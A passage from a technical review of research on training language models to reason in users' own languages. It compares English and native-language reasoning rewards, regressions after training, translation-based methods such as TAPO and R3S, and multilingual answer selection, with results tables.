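The lead was larger, at 4.0 points, on questions in languages that a model hadn't trained on. The native-language reward doesn't teach a model trained to reason in Thai, for example, which language to use for a French question. On such questions, models trained with this reward used their training language for 51% of traces, the language of the question for 35% and English for 9%. This confusion may explain part of the larger lead, but it can't explain the lead in languages that the models did train on.

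Some individual results are much worse for native-language reasoning. For the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, English reasoning led by more than ten points on easy mathematics after training on Spanish, Thai or Swahili questions, and by 6.6 points after training on all 11 languages. The 6.6-point lead applies only to this model and these easy problems. Across all the tasks the same model hadn't trained on, English reasoning led by 2.4 points after multilingual training.

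#### How much could be chance?

Dobler and colleagues ran each configuration only once, with a single random seed, so there are no repeated runs to show how much results vary by chance. The smaller Gemma model provides a rough substitute. In six languages, the English-reasoning reward failed to change its behaviour, and it mostly reasoned in the language of the question anyway. (In Chinese, it began with 78% of its traces in English and ended with 80% in Chinese. By the arithmetic of the reward, that should happen only if its Chinese attempts were at least a third more accurate than its English ones.) Both versions of the model therefore reasoned mainly in the same language on questions in the training language, but their results still differed:

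| Training language | Gain with native-language reward | Gain with ineffective English-reasoning reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| German | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| French | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Japanese | −0.8 | 3.6 |
| Bengali | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Telugu | 1.8 | 3.9 |

The gains are in percentage points, averaged over new kinds of tasks in 11 languages. The differences range from 2.5 points in favour of the native-language reward to 4.4 points against it. The runs in each pair aren't true repeats, because the rewards differed and the models may have used different languages on questions outside the training language. Still, a gap of two or three points for one model in one language could easily be noise. The average lead is more reliable because it draws on 42 pairs of runs.

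### Skills that training damaged

A model can also lose abilities through training. Qwen3-8B, a version of the model that Alibaba had already trained to reason, originally solved about 39% of the problems in the three harder levels of PolyMath. The table shows how many percentage points it lost after training on the generated puzzles, averaged over 18 languages.

| Language of the training questions | English-reasoning reward | Native-language reward |
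|---|---|---|
| Spanish | −8.6 | not trained |
| Thai | −10.4 | not trained |
| German | −12.7 | −22.7 |
| Russian | −17.4 | −26.4 |
| Swahili | −25.7 | not trained |
| Telugu | −28.5 | not trained |
| Chinese | −37.4 | −34.2 |
| All 11 languages | −8.9 | not trained |

The English-reasoning column shows the effect of the training questions' language alone, because the reward favoured English in every row. The losses still ranged from 8.6 to 37.4 points, and the model trained on Chinese questions lost almost all its ability on hard problems. A shortage of text in the training language doesn't explain the ranking, since Chinese caused the largest loss and Thai caused a smaller one than German. Training on English questions caused only small losses on average.

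Compared with rewarding English reasoning, rewarding reasoning in the user's own language lowered scores by a further 10.0 points in German and 9.0 points in Russian. In Chinese, the native-language reward did slightly less damage than the English-reasoning reward, but both lowered scores severely.

The base models, by contrast, gained between 6.5 and 17.2 points on hard mathematics questions in the training language, from very low starting scores. Qwen3-8B and its base version started far apart on these questions but finished with similar averages, 24.6% and 21.3%.

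Another loss came from the choice of training language alone. The evaluation included tasks built around English text, such as counting letters, sorting words or spelling them backwards. When Dobler and colleagues trained the non-base Qwen3 models on Swahili or Telugu questions, performance on these tasks collapsed in many languages, but not in the training language. The reward favoured English reasoning in these runs too, so native-language reasoning can't be the cause. None of the other training languages had this effect, nor did training on all of them together.

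Two cases in the Gemma family depended on the rewarded language. With the native-language reward, the 1-billion-parameter model got worse at easy mathematics after training on Swahili, and the 4-billion-parameter model did so after training on Bengali. With the English-reasoning reward, both improved. These averages include many languages besides the one the model trained on. Looking at the languages separately, over all new tasks, shows that the two cases differ:

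| Model and training language | Language of the test | Native-language reward | English-reasoning reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1B, Swahili | Swahili | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| Gemma 1B, Swahili | Spanish | −3.2 | +5.1 |
| Gemma 4B, Bengali | Bengali | −3.0 | +9.4 |
| Gemma 4B, Bengali | English | −7.7 | +4.7 |

The native-language reward did little harm to Swahili speakers using the smaller model, and most of the harm was to speakers of other languages. Bengali speakers using the larger model would have been better off without the training. But the smaller model didn't regress after training on Bengali, and neither did the larger one after training on Swahili. A developer therefore can't tell from one model whether another will regress in the same way.

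Some of this damage may be avoidable. Dobler and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting away from the starting model. They note that adding one might reduce the regressions but could also limit the gains. They also used the same training settings throughout, so adjusting them for each model and language might help.

### German questions, English reasoning

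In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) found that training on German or Chinese questions worked better than training on English ones. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems and machine translations of them, rewarding correct answers. On MGSM, the model trained on German averaged 71.5% accuracy across ten languages, compared with 66.0% for the model trained on Chinese and 62.7% for the one trained on English. The order was the same for SmolLM3. They report in their conference slides that the trends hold for larger models.

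The models trained on German and Chinese had stopped reasoning in those languages, as models often do when training rewards only correct answers, so this is a weaker argument for training in the user's language than it seems. The table shows results on translated MATH500 problems, including attempts to enforce the language with a prompt alone and with a prompt plus a reward.

| Training | Questions | Outputs in the question's language | Accuracy |
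|---|---|---|---|
| English | German | 96.2% | 50.9% |
| German | German | 0.0% | 60.7% |
| German, with prompt | German | 0.0% | 60.8% |
| German, with prompt and reward | German | 99.9% | 49.3% |
| English | Chinese | 89.0% | 53.7% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.0% | 61.3% |
| Chinese, with prompt | Chinese | 99.6% | 53.3% |
| Chinese, with prompt and reward | Chinese | 99.8% | 56.2% |

Accuracy is closely tied to the output language. Prompting the model trained on German to use German did not change the language of its answers to German questions, and its accuracy stayed the same. A similar prompt got the model trained on Chinese to use Chinese, and its accuracy fell by 8.0 points. Across all six test languages, the prompt and reward together lowered accuracy from 61.4% to 52.0% for the German-trained model and from 61.3% to 53.9% for the Chinese-trained model.

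The model trained on English questions still answered German questions in German, so comparing German with English training also compares two reasoning languages. When both models reasoned in German, the one trained on German scored 1.6 points lower on German questions. In the equivalent Chinese comparison, the model trained on Chinese scored 2.5 points higher. Most of the apparent benefit of training on German or Chinese questions seems to come from learning to answer them in English.

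Huang and colleagues also think the gains probably come partly from the freedom to change language. They suggest that German's complex grammar may contribute too, and they argue that German training disturbs the model's internal representations less than English training does. Their measurements give this last claim little support, since the average shift was 41.24 after German training and 41.33 after English training, a difference of about 0.2%.

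Enforcing German didn't make the model worse at mathematics in general. Its accuracy on English questions was 62.8% before and 62.4% after. In the paper's example of what went wrong in German, a mathematics club sells 54 biscuits at three for a dollar, 20 cupcakes at $2 each and 35 brownies at $1 each, after spending $15 on baking. The unrestricted model reasoned in English, keeping the German word "Kekse" for the biscuits, and reached the correct profit of $78. The model restricted to German found the right number of biscuit sets, 18, but charged $2 for each instead of $1. It also halved the number of cupcakes before multiplying by the price, and answered $76.

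Results from Dobler and colleagues support this reading, because they controlled the reasoning language directly. For their smallest base model, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters, the average gains on new tasks were:

| Training questions | English-reasoning reward | Native-language reward |
|---|---|---|
| English | 21.2 | same reward |
| German | 22.5 | 19.9 |
| Russian | 22.6 | 19.8 |
| Japanese | 22.7 | 19.4 |

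Training on questions in another language helped slightly more than training on English questions if the model reasoned in English, and slightly less if it didn't. These differences are small enough that repeated runs are needed to confirm them. However, questions in the user's language clearly helped on the kinds of puzzles used in training. With the reward for English reasoning, training on Swahili questions raised accuracy in Swahili by an average of 32.2 points across the nine models, compared with 17.3 for training on English questions. A developer can therefore teach a model to understand Swahili questions by training on them, without also rewarding it for reasoning in Swahili.

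### Competition problems in Chinese

Reasoning in Chinese also performed worse than reasoning in English under a stricter reward, even though models have plenty of Chinese text to learn from. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) translated DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, into Chinese and trained Qwen2.5-7B on it with the same settings as for the English version. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 if a detector classified the output as Chinese, and 0 otherwise. They needed this rule because the model otherwise reasoned in English even when the questions were in Chinese.

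Models trained to reason in Chinese consistently performed worse than those trained to reason in English. The paper shows the gap only in a chart and doesn't specify whether the test questions were also in Chinese. If they were in English, only the Chinese-trained models had to work across two languages. The translations came from GPT-4.1-nano, a small model that may have introduced mistakes. The result is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect found in the other studies than for its size.

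### Longer reasoning and larger losses

The largest losses are in competition mathematics. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* gave models the same questions in nine languages and compared reasoning in English with reasoning in the language of the question. The researchers steered the models by starting each trace with a phrase in the desired language, which usually lowers accuracy because the models haven't been trained to reason that way. The table shows results on 60 AIME problems for Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, an NVIDIA reasoning model.

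| Language of the question | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in that language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 69.7% | 47.3% |
| Chinese | 70.7% | 41.0% |
| Thai | 66.0% | 20.3% |
| Swahili | 65.7% | 12.0% |
| Telugu | 56.7% | 9.3% |
| Average of nine languages | 65.5% | 24.7% |

The model understood the Swahili questions well enough to solve almost two-thirds of them when reasoning in English, but it had much more trouble carrying out a long argument in Swahili. Increasing model size alone didn't fix this. Among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the 32-billion-parameter model reasoning in any of the nine languages did no better than the 7-billion-parameter model reasoning in English.

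These figures measure joint accuracy. The language requirement makes little difference for most models and languages. An exception is the 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which scored only 6.0% when asked to reason in Japanese. Only 25.3% of its outputs were sufficiently Japanese, and many of the others had switched to Chinese.

On MMLU-ProX, where questions usually need much shorter traces, native-language reasoning was competitive with English in languages with a moderate or large amount of training text. The 32-billion-parameter model did better in Chinese and French than in English. The researchers conclude that the gap between English and native-language reasoning grows as the reasoning gets longer. MMLU-ProX also covers general knowledge, so length isn't the only difference between the benchmarks, but the explanation fits the kinds of mistakes they found. On AIME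 problems, failures to produce a usable output, such as endless repetition, made up 11.3% of another model's errors when it reasoned in the language of the question, but only 0.7% when it reasoned in English.

Some of the loss also comes from traces reaching the token limit. On AIME, the 32-billion-parameter model's Telugu traces averaged about 31,100 tokens, close to the limit of 32,768, while English traces on the same questions averaged 10,700. Models often split Telugu text into many more tokens than English text, so the same argument uses more of the limit. Traces that get stuck in a loop also run until they reach it.

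Specialised training can widen the gap. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on a further trillion tokens of mathematical text in English and Chinese. After the researchers fine-tuned both models on the same English traces, the mathematical version did slightly better on French MATH500 questions when reasoning in English (90.6% against 89.6%). When it reasoned in French, its joint accuracy was 21.2%, compared with 67.2% for the ordinary version. It also did far worse when reasoning in Chinese, even though the extra text included Chinese.

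Fine-tuning on a small set of reasoning traces in the target language helps a great deal. Qwen3-8B-Base's joint accuracy when reasoning in the target language was 44.1 points higher on MATH500 and 14.6 points higher on AIME after fine-tuning on 1,000 translated traces than after fine-tuning on the same traces in English. Part of the gain came from staying in the target language, which the model trained on English traces often failed to do.

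### Why the estimates differ so much

Practice probably explains much of the difference between a 40.8-point loss and a 2.8-point loss. The Nemotron model had to reason in languages in which it had apparently done little long reasoning, while Dobler and colleagues trained each model for 500 steps in the language they tested. Their puzzles and school problems also tend to require shorter reasoning than AIME problems, and their average includes only models that already sometimes used the target language.

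The tests also varied in difficulty. Huang and colleagues did train with a language reward, but their German-trained model lost 9.4 points on MATH500, whose problems are harder than those in MGSM. That loss is an average across six languages, though the model had practised reasoning only in German. In Japanese, its accuracy fell by 18.5 points, from 60.1% to 41.6%.

The rewards themselves had different effects on how a model learned from mixed groups of answers. This table leaves out the reward for format.

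| Output | Dobler and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Li, Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the favoured language | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, in another language | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, in the favoured language | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong, in another language | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the reward from Huang and colleagues, a wrong German answer earns as much as a correct English one. While a model still uses both languages, some of its training reinforces writing in German whether or not the mathematics is right. Once every output is in German, the language reward cancels out and only correctness matters. The rule from Li, Pan and colleagues never rewards wrong answers, but it discards what the model could learn from a correct English solution. With the bonus from Dobler and colleagues, the model can keep learning from both languages while it shifts towards the favoured one.

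No experiment has compared these three rewards on the same model and questions, so their separate contributions to the losses are unknown.

### Fikiria

A pupil who doesn't read English can't learn from a solution written in English, even if it's correct. Lundin and colleagues developed Fikiria, a training method for Swahili mathematics, with such pupils in mind. They started with AfriqueQwen, a set of Qwen3 models that other researchers had trained further on text in 20 African languages. They fine-tuned these models on about 2,300 worked solutions in Swahili, then trained them with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

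The Fikiria reward combines correctness (weighted at 0.5) with ChrF++ overlap with a Swahili reference trace (weighted at 0.25). An output scores zero if it is too short, lacks the required tags or contains no equation in its reasoning. Swahili text naturally overlaps more with the reference than English text does, so the reward favors Swahili without directly checking the language. If a typical Swahili trace had an overlap of 0.6 and an English one 0.1, the Swahili trace would receive an extra 0.125, enough to offset an accuracy advantage of 25 percentage points for English.

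The researchers avoided using learned scores as rewards because a model in training might exploit such scores, but they used one, SSA-COMET, to remove poor translations from the training data. The Swahili references are GPT-4.1's literal translations of English solutions, so Fikiria rewards both Swahili wording and the steps of the English solutions.

#### Accuracy and its sources

The best Fikiria model, with 14 billion parameters, scored its 79.2% on the 250 Swahili problems in AfriMGSM, a human translation of MGSM into African languages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 68.0% with the same prompt and scoring. Much of that lead may come from answer formatting, since the scorer rejected answers such as "$18" when the correct answer was listed as "18". In an earlier evaluation that used the best prompt for each model, GPT-4o scored 78.8%.

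To find out what the fine-tuning contributed, Lundin and colleagues trained ordinary Qwen3 models with and without it:

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO only | Fine-tuning, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.8% | 51.2% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52.8% | 53.6% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.0% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| AfriqueQwen-8B | 36.4% | not tested | 74.0% |
| AfriqueQwen-14B | 27.2% | not tested | 79.2% |

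Each figure has a standard error of about three points and comes from a single training run. Fine-tuning on Swahili solutions helped the 14-billion-parameter model most and made no clear difference to the largest one. The earlier training on African languages helped more. With identical later training, AfriqueQwen scored 16.4 points higher than Qwen3 at 8 billion parameters and 13.6 points higher at 14 billion. The smaller AfriqueQwen model also scored higher than Qwen3-32B, although that gap is close to the margin of error.

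None of these runs rewarded English reasoning, so they can't show how much accuracy was lost by reasoning in Swahili. The nearest comparison is TAPO, a method that has the model translate the question into English and then reason in English. It reached 72.1% on MGSM in Swahili with a model of only 3 billion parameters. The models and test sets differ, but the figure suggests that reasoning in English is still an efficient way to get the correct answer.

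#### What the Swahili readers preferred

Accuracy doesn't measure how good an explanation is, so two native speakers compared 54 pairs of solutions from Fikiria and GPT-4o without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred GPT-4o overall, by an estimated 24.5 points (95% credible interval 9 to 40). They agreed on only 41% of the pairs. One rated about half the pairs as ties and the other rated none as ties, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Both were co-authors of the study, but any bias towards their own model would have worked against this result.

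Their reasons match what the reward measured, which was overlap with the reference. A model can raise that overlap without explaining the steps any better to a pupil. When they preferred Fikiria, they most often cited its better Swahili (12 of 22 cases). When they preferred GPT-4o, they usually cited a clearer explanation or better reasoning, and mentioned its Swahili in only about 10% of cases.

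## Can a training signal avoid fixing one language for reasoning?

A training signal can leave the language of reasoning open, but models free to use any language mostly reason in English. *ExpLang* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to pick a reasoning language for each question, and by the end of training it had largely returned to English. Other methods focus on understanding the question instead of on the reasoning trace, since a model that misinterprets a Swahili question will probably get it wrong whatever language it reasons in.

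### Where the gap arises

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, divide answering a Swahili question into three stages. The model works out what the question means, reasons about it (mostly in English, for the models they tested) and writes an answer in Swahili. They measured how much accuracy the model loses in the first stage by starting its reasoning trace with a sentence giving the benchmark's own English version of the question. They tested the last stage by taking the answer from the trace instead of from the final response.

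Let $S_0$ be the model's accuracy without help, $S_U$ its accuracy with the English question, $S_T$ its accuracy with the answer taken from the trace, and $S_{UT}$ its accuracy with both changes. The loss due to misunderstanding is then

$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_U - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_T)\big]$$

which averages the benefit of the English question with and without the other change. Kang and colleagues calculate the loss from writing the answer in the same way. They attribute the rest of the gap to reasoning.

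On the easiest level of PolyMath, Qwen3-4B solved 96.5% of the English problems and 29.3% of the Swahili ones, a gap of 67 points. By this formula, about 59 of those points come from misunderstanding, 2 from writing the answer and 6 from reasoning.

| Language of the question | Without help | With the English question in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96.5% | 95.2% |
| German | 88.0% | 89.6% |
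| Thai | 85.1% | 92.0% |
| Telugu | 69.9% | 87.7% |
| Swahili | 29.3% | 88.0% |

The pattern was similar on competition problems, where giving the model the question in English raised Swahili accuracy from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the 53.9% for English. But in German, misunderstanding the question explains only about a fifth of the gap on the easy problems. The share attributed to reasoning is the rest of the gap, so it could include other causes, such as errors in the German versions of the problems.

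These results explain why a model that reasons in English does worse on Swahili questions, but not why making a model reason in Swahili can hurt its performance so much, as it did for the Nemotron model on AIME problems. Understanding the question still matters when a model reasons in Swahili. *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026) tested models that had each learned to reason in one language. Giving them the questions in English helped the Swahili model about four times as much as the models for three European languages, although each kept reasoning in its own language.

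A reward on the reasoning trace may therefore correct the wrong stage. Suppose a model takes the 300 shillings in the tray question to be the cost of all 12 trays and calculates 4,200 − 300 = 3,900. The answer is wrong, but the arithmetic is sound. A correctness reward makes the whole trace less likely, including the arithmetic, without identifying which words the model misread. A similarity reward does much the same because the trace differs from the English one.

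Kang and colleagues' own remedy leaves the reasoning model unchanged. A small classifier uses the model's internal state to flag questions it seems to have misunderstood. GPT-4.1 then translates those questions into English, and the model tries again with the translation in its trace. This raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on the easy problems from 81.1% to 88.0%, compared with 89.4% when GPT-4.1 translated everything. Only 19% of all questions needed translating, but 86% of the Swahili ones did. Translating into Spanish, Arabic, Thai or Telugu instead of English worked less well overall, as one would expect of a model that reasons in English.

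### Rewarding the translation

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model understood the question. In *TAPO*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with ordinary GRPO on Swahili problems, and its accuracy on the Swahili part of MGSM rose from about 13% to 39%. In one problem, a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as many of white, and the task is to find the total number of bolts. The trained model misread this as a question about two bird cages and half as much space for pet birds, but it still answered 3, which is correct and would have earned the full reward.

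Their method, TAPO, in which the model reasons in English from its own translation of the question, scores the translation and the answer separately. The translation reward is its ChrF++ overlap with the original English question, the measure that Fikiria applies to whole Swahili traces. The reasoning reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. TAPO turns each reward into an advantage within the group, as GRPO does. The tokens of the reasoning receive only the reasoning advantage $A^{\text{reason}}$, while those of the translation receive a mixture:

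$$A = \alpha A^{\text{trans}} + (1-\alpha)A^{\text{reason}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.25$$

Suppose a group has two outputs, both with the correct answer, and their translations score 0.8 and 0.6. Adding the answer and translation rewards would give totals of 1.8 and 1.6, and the second output would get an advantage of −1 throughout, even though its reasoning was correct. Under TAPO, the reasoning in both outputs gets an advantage of 0, and the translations get +0.25 and −0.25.

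Because $\alpha$ is small, the answer's correctness affects the translation's advantage more than the translation's quality does. If the output with the better translation had the wrong answer and the other output had the right one, the better translation would get an advantage of −0.5. Huang, Lai and colleagues chose the mixture partly to stop the model from exploiting the translation score.

The table shows accuracy on MGSM after training on Bengali, Japanese, Swahili, Telugu and Thai questions.

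| Training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Swahili | Telugu | Average of five training languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 19.9% | 44.8% |
| GRPO, reasoning in English | 39.0% | 51.0% | 65.2% |
| GRPO, translating first | 40.9% | 51.2% | 65.8% |
| TAPO | 49.0% | 52.7% | 67.3% |

Ordinary GRPO produced most of the improvement. The translation reward added only 1.5 points on average. It added 8.1 points in Swahili, where the model's comprehension was weakest, but accuracy fell slightly in Bengali and Japanese. A version that scored translations without an English original did nearly as well, averaging 66.8%.

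TAPO fixes English as the language of reasoning. But it doesn't compare the reasoning with a reference trace, so the model can solve the tray problem by either method without losing reward.

### Training translation and reasoning together

*Self-Improving Multilingual Long Reasoning via Translation-Reasoning Integrated Training* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced TRIT, a method meant to improve understanding without moving the reasoning into English. The researchers later renamed it R3S. The details and results below come from the revised paper, *R3S* (2026), unless noted otherwise.

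Training starts from English problems with known answers. The model translates each problem into another language, such as Thai, then tries to solve the translated version while reasoning in English. The translation gets a reward of 1 if at least one of six attempts is correct, and 0 otherwise. This reward can detect errors that matter for the mathematics but hardly affect a general translation metric. In one Korean example, a translation that turned "parallelogram" into "quadrilateral" had a COMET score of 0.872, while the accurate translation scored 0.831.

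However, a reward of zero is ambiguous, because the model may be unable to solve the problem even when the translation is correct. R3S therefore trains translation only on problems that the model solves in English at least a third of the time. This filter reduced the share of correct translations that received zero reward from 31.3% to 5.2%.

A model that grades its own translations could also learn to write Thai that only it can understand, but the evidence is against this. DeepSeek-V3.2 rated translations from the model trained with the filter better in 56.3% of comparisons, and those from the model trained without it better in 15.6%. Translation of general text also improved.

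The model then practises solving the translated problems in Thai, making six attempts at each. A correct answer earns 1 if the whole output is in Thai, has the right format and doesn't get stuck repeating itself. A wrong answer that meets the same conditions earns 0.1, and everything else earns 0. If all six attempts fail, the model gets the first 200 or so tokens of one of its own correct English solutions as a hint and tries six more times in Thai. With the hint, it solved 70% to 80% of these problems at least once.

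The hints help a model when all its attempts fail, which is what supporters say similarity rewards do. They still lead the model towards the English method, but the reward depends on the answer, so a Thai solution loses no reward for departing from the hint.

The table shows average joint accuracy on MMATH in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai, with plain accuracy in brackets where it differs by more than a point.

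| Training | DeepSeek-distilled 1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 0.4% (41.9%) | 0.0% (48.1%) | 0.0% (63.0%) |
| Correctness reward and a language bonus of 0.1 | 24.1% (32.0%) | 36.7% | 55.5% |
| M-Thinker | 29.8% | 36.8% | 55.9% |
| R3S without the filter or hints | 30.1% | 44.1% | 60.3% |
| R3S | 36.1% | 47.4% | 63.7% |

Qwen3-4B trained with R3S was as accurate when reasoning in the user's language as a version trained on correct answers alone was when reasoning in English. This is much better than most earlier comparisons, in which native-language reasoning lost several points. But the two versions were trained differently, so the result doesn't show that the choice of language no longer matters. The project's code page, NJUNLP's *TRIT*, reports that Qwen3-1.7B reached 52.1% with the original version of the method when it could reason in any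 language. The revised method reached 47.4% with the language fixed, so freedom to use English probably still helps.

Translation training accounts for only part of the gain. When Liu and colleagues left it out of the full method, Qwen3-1.7B's joint accuracy fell by 2.8 points to 44.6%, still far above the 36.7% with the language bonus. The repetition penalty may explain some of the rest. On AIME problems, 30.7% of outputs from the model with the language bonus were repetitive, compared with 9.8% for R3S.

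M-Thinker's similarity reward gave the two Qwen3 models almost no advantage over the language bonus. Liu and colleagues explain that Qwen3-1.7B's traces already matched English ones closely before training, when an AI judge scored their alignment at 0.930. But the untrained model almost never reasoned in the user's language, so the judge was probably comparing English traces with other English traces. After training, the score was 0.923 for M-Thinker and 0.947 for R3S, which doesn't reward alignment.

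None of the five languages is low-resource, and the largest model had 4 billion parameters. It is not yet known whether a model that struggles to write Swahili could produce useful training problems for itself this way.

### The best answer in 17 languages

TAPO and R3S each fix the reasoning language in advance. Developers could instead let a model use several, in case one language succeeds where another fails. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Could Thinking Multilingually Empower LLM Reasoning?*, estimated the potential gain. They gave three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters the same questions in 17 languages and counted a question as solved if at least one answer was right. On GPQA, a test of advanced science, this raised the score from about 45% to about 90%. Asking each question in 17 languages also gave a score nearly 10 points higher than asking it 17 times in English.

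That figure is an upper bound because it assumes a selector that finds the correct answer whenever there is one, which in practice would require the answer key.

It is also inflated by guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so four independent random guesses would include the right one with probability

$$1 - 0.75^4 \approx 68\%$$

and 17 guesses would include it 99% of the time. A model that gives more varied wrong answers therefore gets a higher upper bound without reasoning any better. The table compares four English attempts with attempts in four randomly chosen languages.

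| Model | At least one right, English | At least one right, four languages | Majority vote, English | Majority vote, four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.9% | 70.0% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.4% | 70.2% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 70B | 74.3% | 75.5% | 62.9% | 60.0% |

Using several languages raised the upper bound on accuracy for every model but lowered majority-vote accuracy, and adding more languages lowered it further. When only one language produces the right answer, the answers from the other languages outvote it.

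Letting a model choose the language brings back the preference for English. When the prompt allowed English, the models usually chose it, in many settings for more than 99% of questions. AI judges had a similar bias. In one comparison of four answers, Llama responded more to the language than to the mathematics or science. It picked the English answer 54.3% of the time when that answer was correct and 45.4% when it was wrong, but picked a correct Hungarian answer only 10.8% of the time.

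### A selector trained to compare languages

Rajaee and colleagues came closer to the upper bound by training a selector for the task. Their outcome reward model, a version of Qwen2.5-3B, estimates the probability that a whole solution is correct. They trained it on about 88,000 solutions to translated GSM8K problems in eight languages, half of them correct. For each MGSM question, the solving model wrote one solution in each of the eight languages, and the reward model picked the highest-scoring one. They compared this with picking among eight solutions in a single language, averaged over the languages. Ki and colleagues' selection by direct utility also stayed within one language.

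| Solving model | Best-scoring of eight in one language | Best-scoring across eight languages | At least one right across eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 73.3% | 83.2% | 93.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 84.0% | 92.4% |
| Ministral 8B | 76.4% | 87.6% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 92.4% | 96.4% |
| Phi-3 7B | 79.5% | 92.8% | 96.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.3% | 77.2% | 88.8% |

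The paper's abstract describes the improvement as up to 10 points, but the gains in its results range from 6.9 to 13.3. The selector was still 4 to 12 points below the upper bound. This gap is smaller than the one for voting on GPQA, but MGSM is easier, and its problems closely resemble the selector's training data.

Much of the gain comes from combining weaker languages with stronger ones. The single-language average includes languages in which the model rarely finds a good solution, while the mixed set always includes English. The mixed set was more accurate than English alone with few attempts, but less accurate with eight. Language sets that included English usually, but not always, did better than those without it.

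The method also needs the question in every language. For a single Swahili user with a good translation system, spending the same computation on eight English attempts would probably work better. Choosing across languages can also skew the result if the reward model scores equally good answers higher in some languages than in others.

### Several languages in one training group

In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) use polyGRPO, a method that includes several languages in training. They sample five outputs for each question. One prompt leaves the language open, and the other four each ask for a language picked at random from ten. An output earns 1 for a correct answer, 1 for the right format, and nothing for the language it uses.

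Suppose the question is easy enough that five English attempts would all be correct, which would leave ordinary GRPO with nothing to learn from. A mixed group might look like this, with every output properly formatted:

| Language requested | Answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the model uses English) | Correct | +0.82 |
| German | Correct | +0.82 |
| Chinese | Correct | +0.82 |
| Thai | Wrong | −1.22 |
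| Swahili | Wrong | −1.22 |

The model now learns from a question it had already mastered in English. Each update changes how likely an output is under the prompt that produced it, which distinguishes this situation from the similar one that leads to drift into English. The negative advantage for the Swahili trace therefore discourages that solution when the prompt asks for Swahili, but doesn't directly teach the model to avoid Swahili. Only the output with no requested language directly affects the model's own choice of language.

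Wu and colleagues trained two models on the arithmetic questions used for MAPO and translations of those questions. Their GRPO baseline used the same multilingual questions but generated only English answers. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests and one common-sense test.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, English | Qwen2.5-7B, all languages | Llama 3 8B, English | Llama 3 8B, all languages |
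|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 49.8% | 45.8% | 32.1% |
| MAPO | 67.5% | 50.4% | 44.9% | 33.5% |
| GRPO with English answers | 66.8% | 54.2% | 46.9% | 36.8% |
| polyGRPO | 70.6% | 56.6% | 48.6% | 38.5% |

Mixing languages gave scores 1.7 to 3.8 points higher than English-only answers, even on English questions. MAPO, which rewards closeness to English solutions, improved the average across all languages by less than 2 points for either model. For Qwen, the largest single difference between polyGRPO and GRPO was on common sense in English, where they scored 82.0% and 75.5%, although all the training questions were arithmetic.

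Some of polyGRPO's lead may come from varied prompts rather than varied languages. A baseline with five differently worded English prompts would help separate the two effects. At test time, Wu and colleagues let the model choose its language and counted correct answers in any language. A model that reasons mostly in English could therefore still score high, and polyGRPO does not ensure that users can read the reasoning trace.

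### Learning which language to use

ExpLang makes the choice of language part of the output. The model writes a language tag, such as "sw" for Swahili, and then reasons in that language. Qwen3-4B originally reasoned only in English, so ExpLang first fine-tuned it on about 7,300 traces that the larger Qwen3-32B wrote in English and 12 other languages.

Reinforcement learning then has two stages. Throughout, a correct answer earns 1, with 0.2 for the right format and 0.2 for reasoning in the language of the tag. For the first quarter of training, there is also a bonus for uncommon languages:

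$$r_{\text{diversity}} = 0.2 \times \frac{k_{\min}}{k}$$

Here $k$ is the number of outputs in the group that use the same language as the one being scored, and $k_{\min}$ is the number in the least-used language. If five of eight outputs are in English, two in Chinese and one in Swahili, each English output gets 0.04, each Chinese one 0.10 and the Swahili one 0.20. The bonus is small enough that a correct English answer still scores higher than a wrong Swahili one.

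For the remaining three-quarters, a different bonus pushes the model towards the languages that work best. An output gets an extra 0.5 if another output in the same language is correct, even if its own answer is wrong. The bonus also favours languages that are already common. If every attempt has a 50% chance of being right, each of the five English outputs has a 94% chance of earning the bonus, each Chinese output has a 50% chance, and the only Swahili output has no chance.

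At the end of the first stage, the model used English no more often than other languages. By the end of the second, English was dominant again. The researchers conclude that English is the most efficient language for this model. That may well be right, since English no longer had a head start when the second stage began. But the bonus would tend to push the model toward a few languages even if all were equally good, so the final share of English isn't a reliable measure of its advantage.

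The gain in accuracy over training in English was small:

| Test | English-only GRPO | ExpLang, free choice | ExpLang, told to use another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 91.4% | 91.5% | 85.6% |
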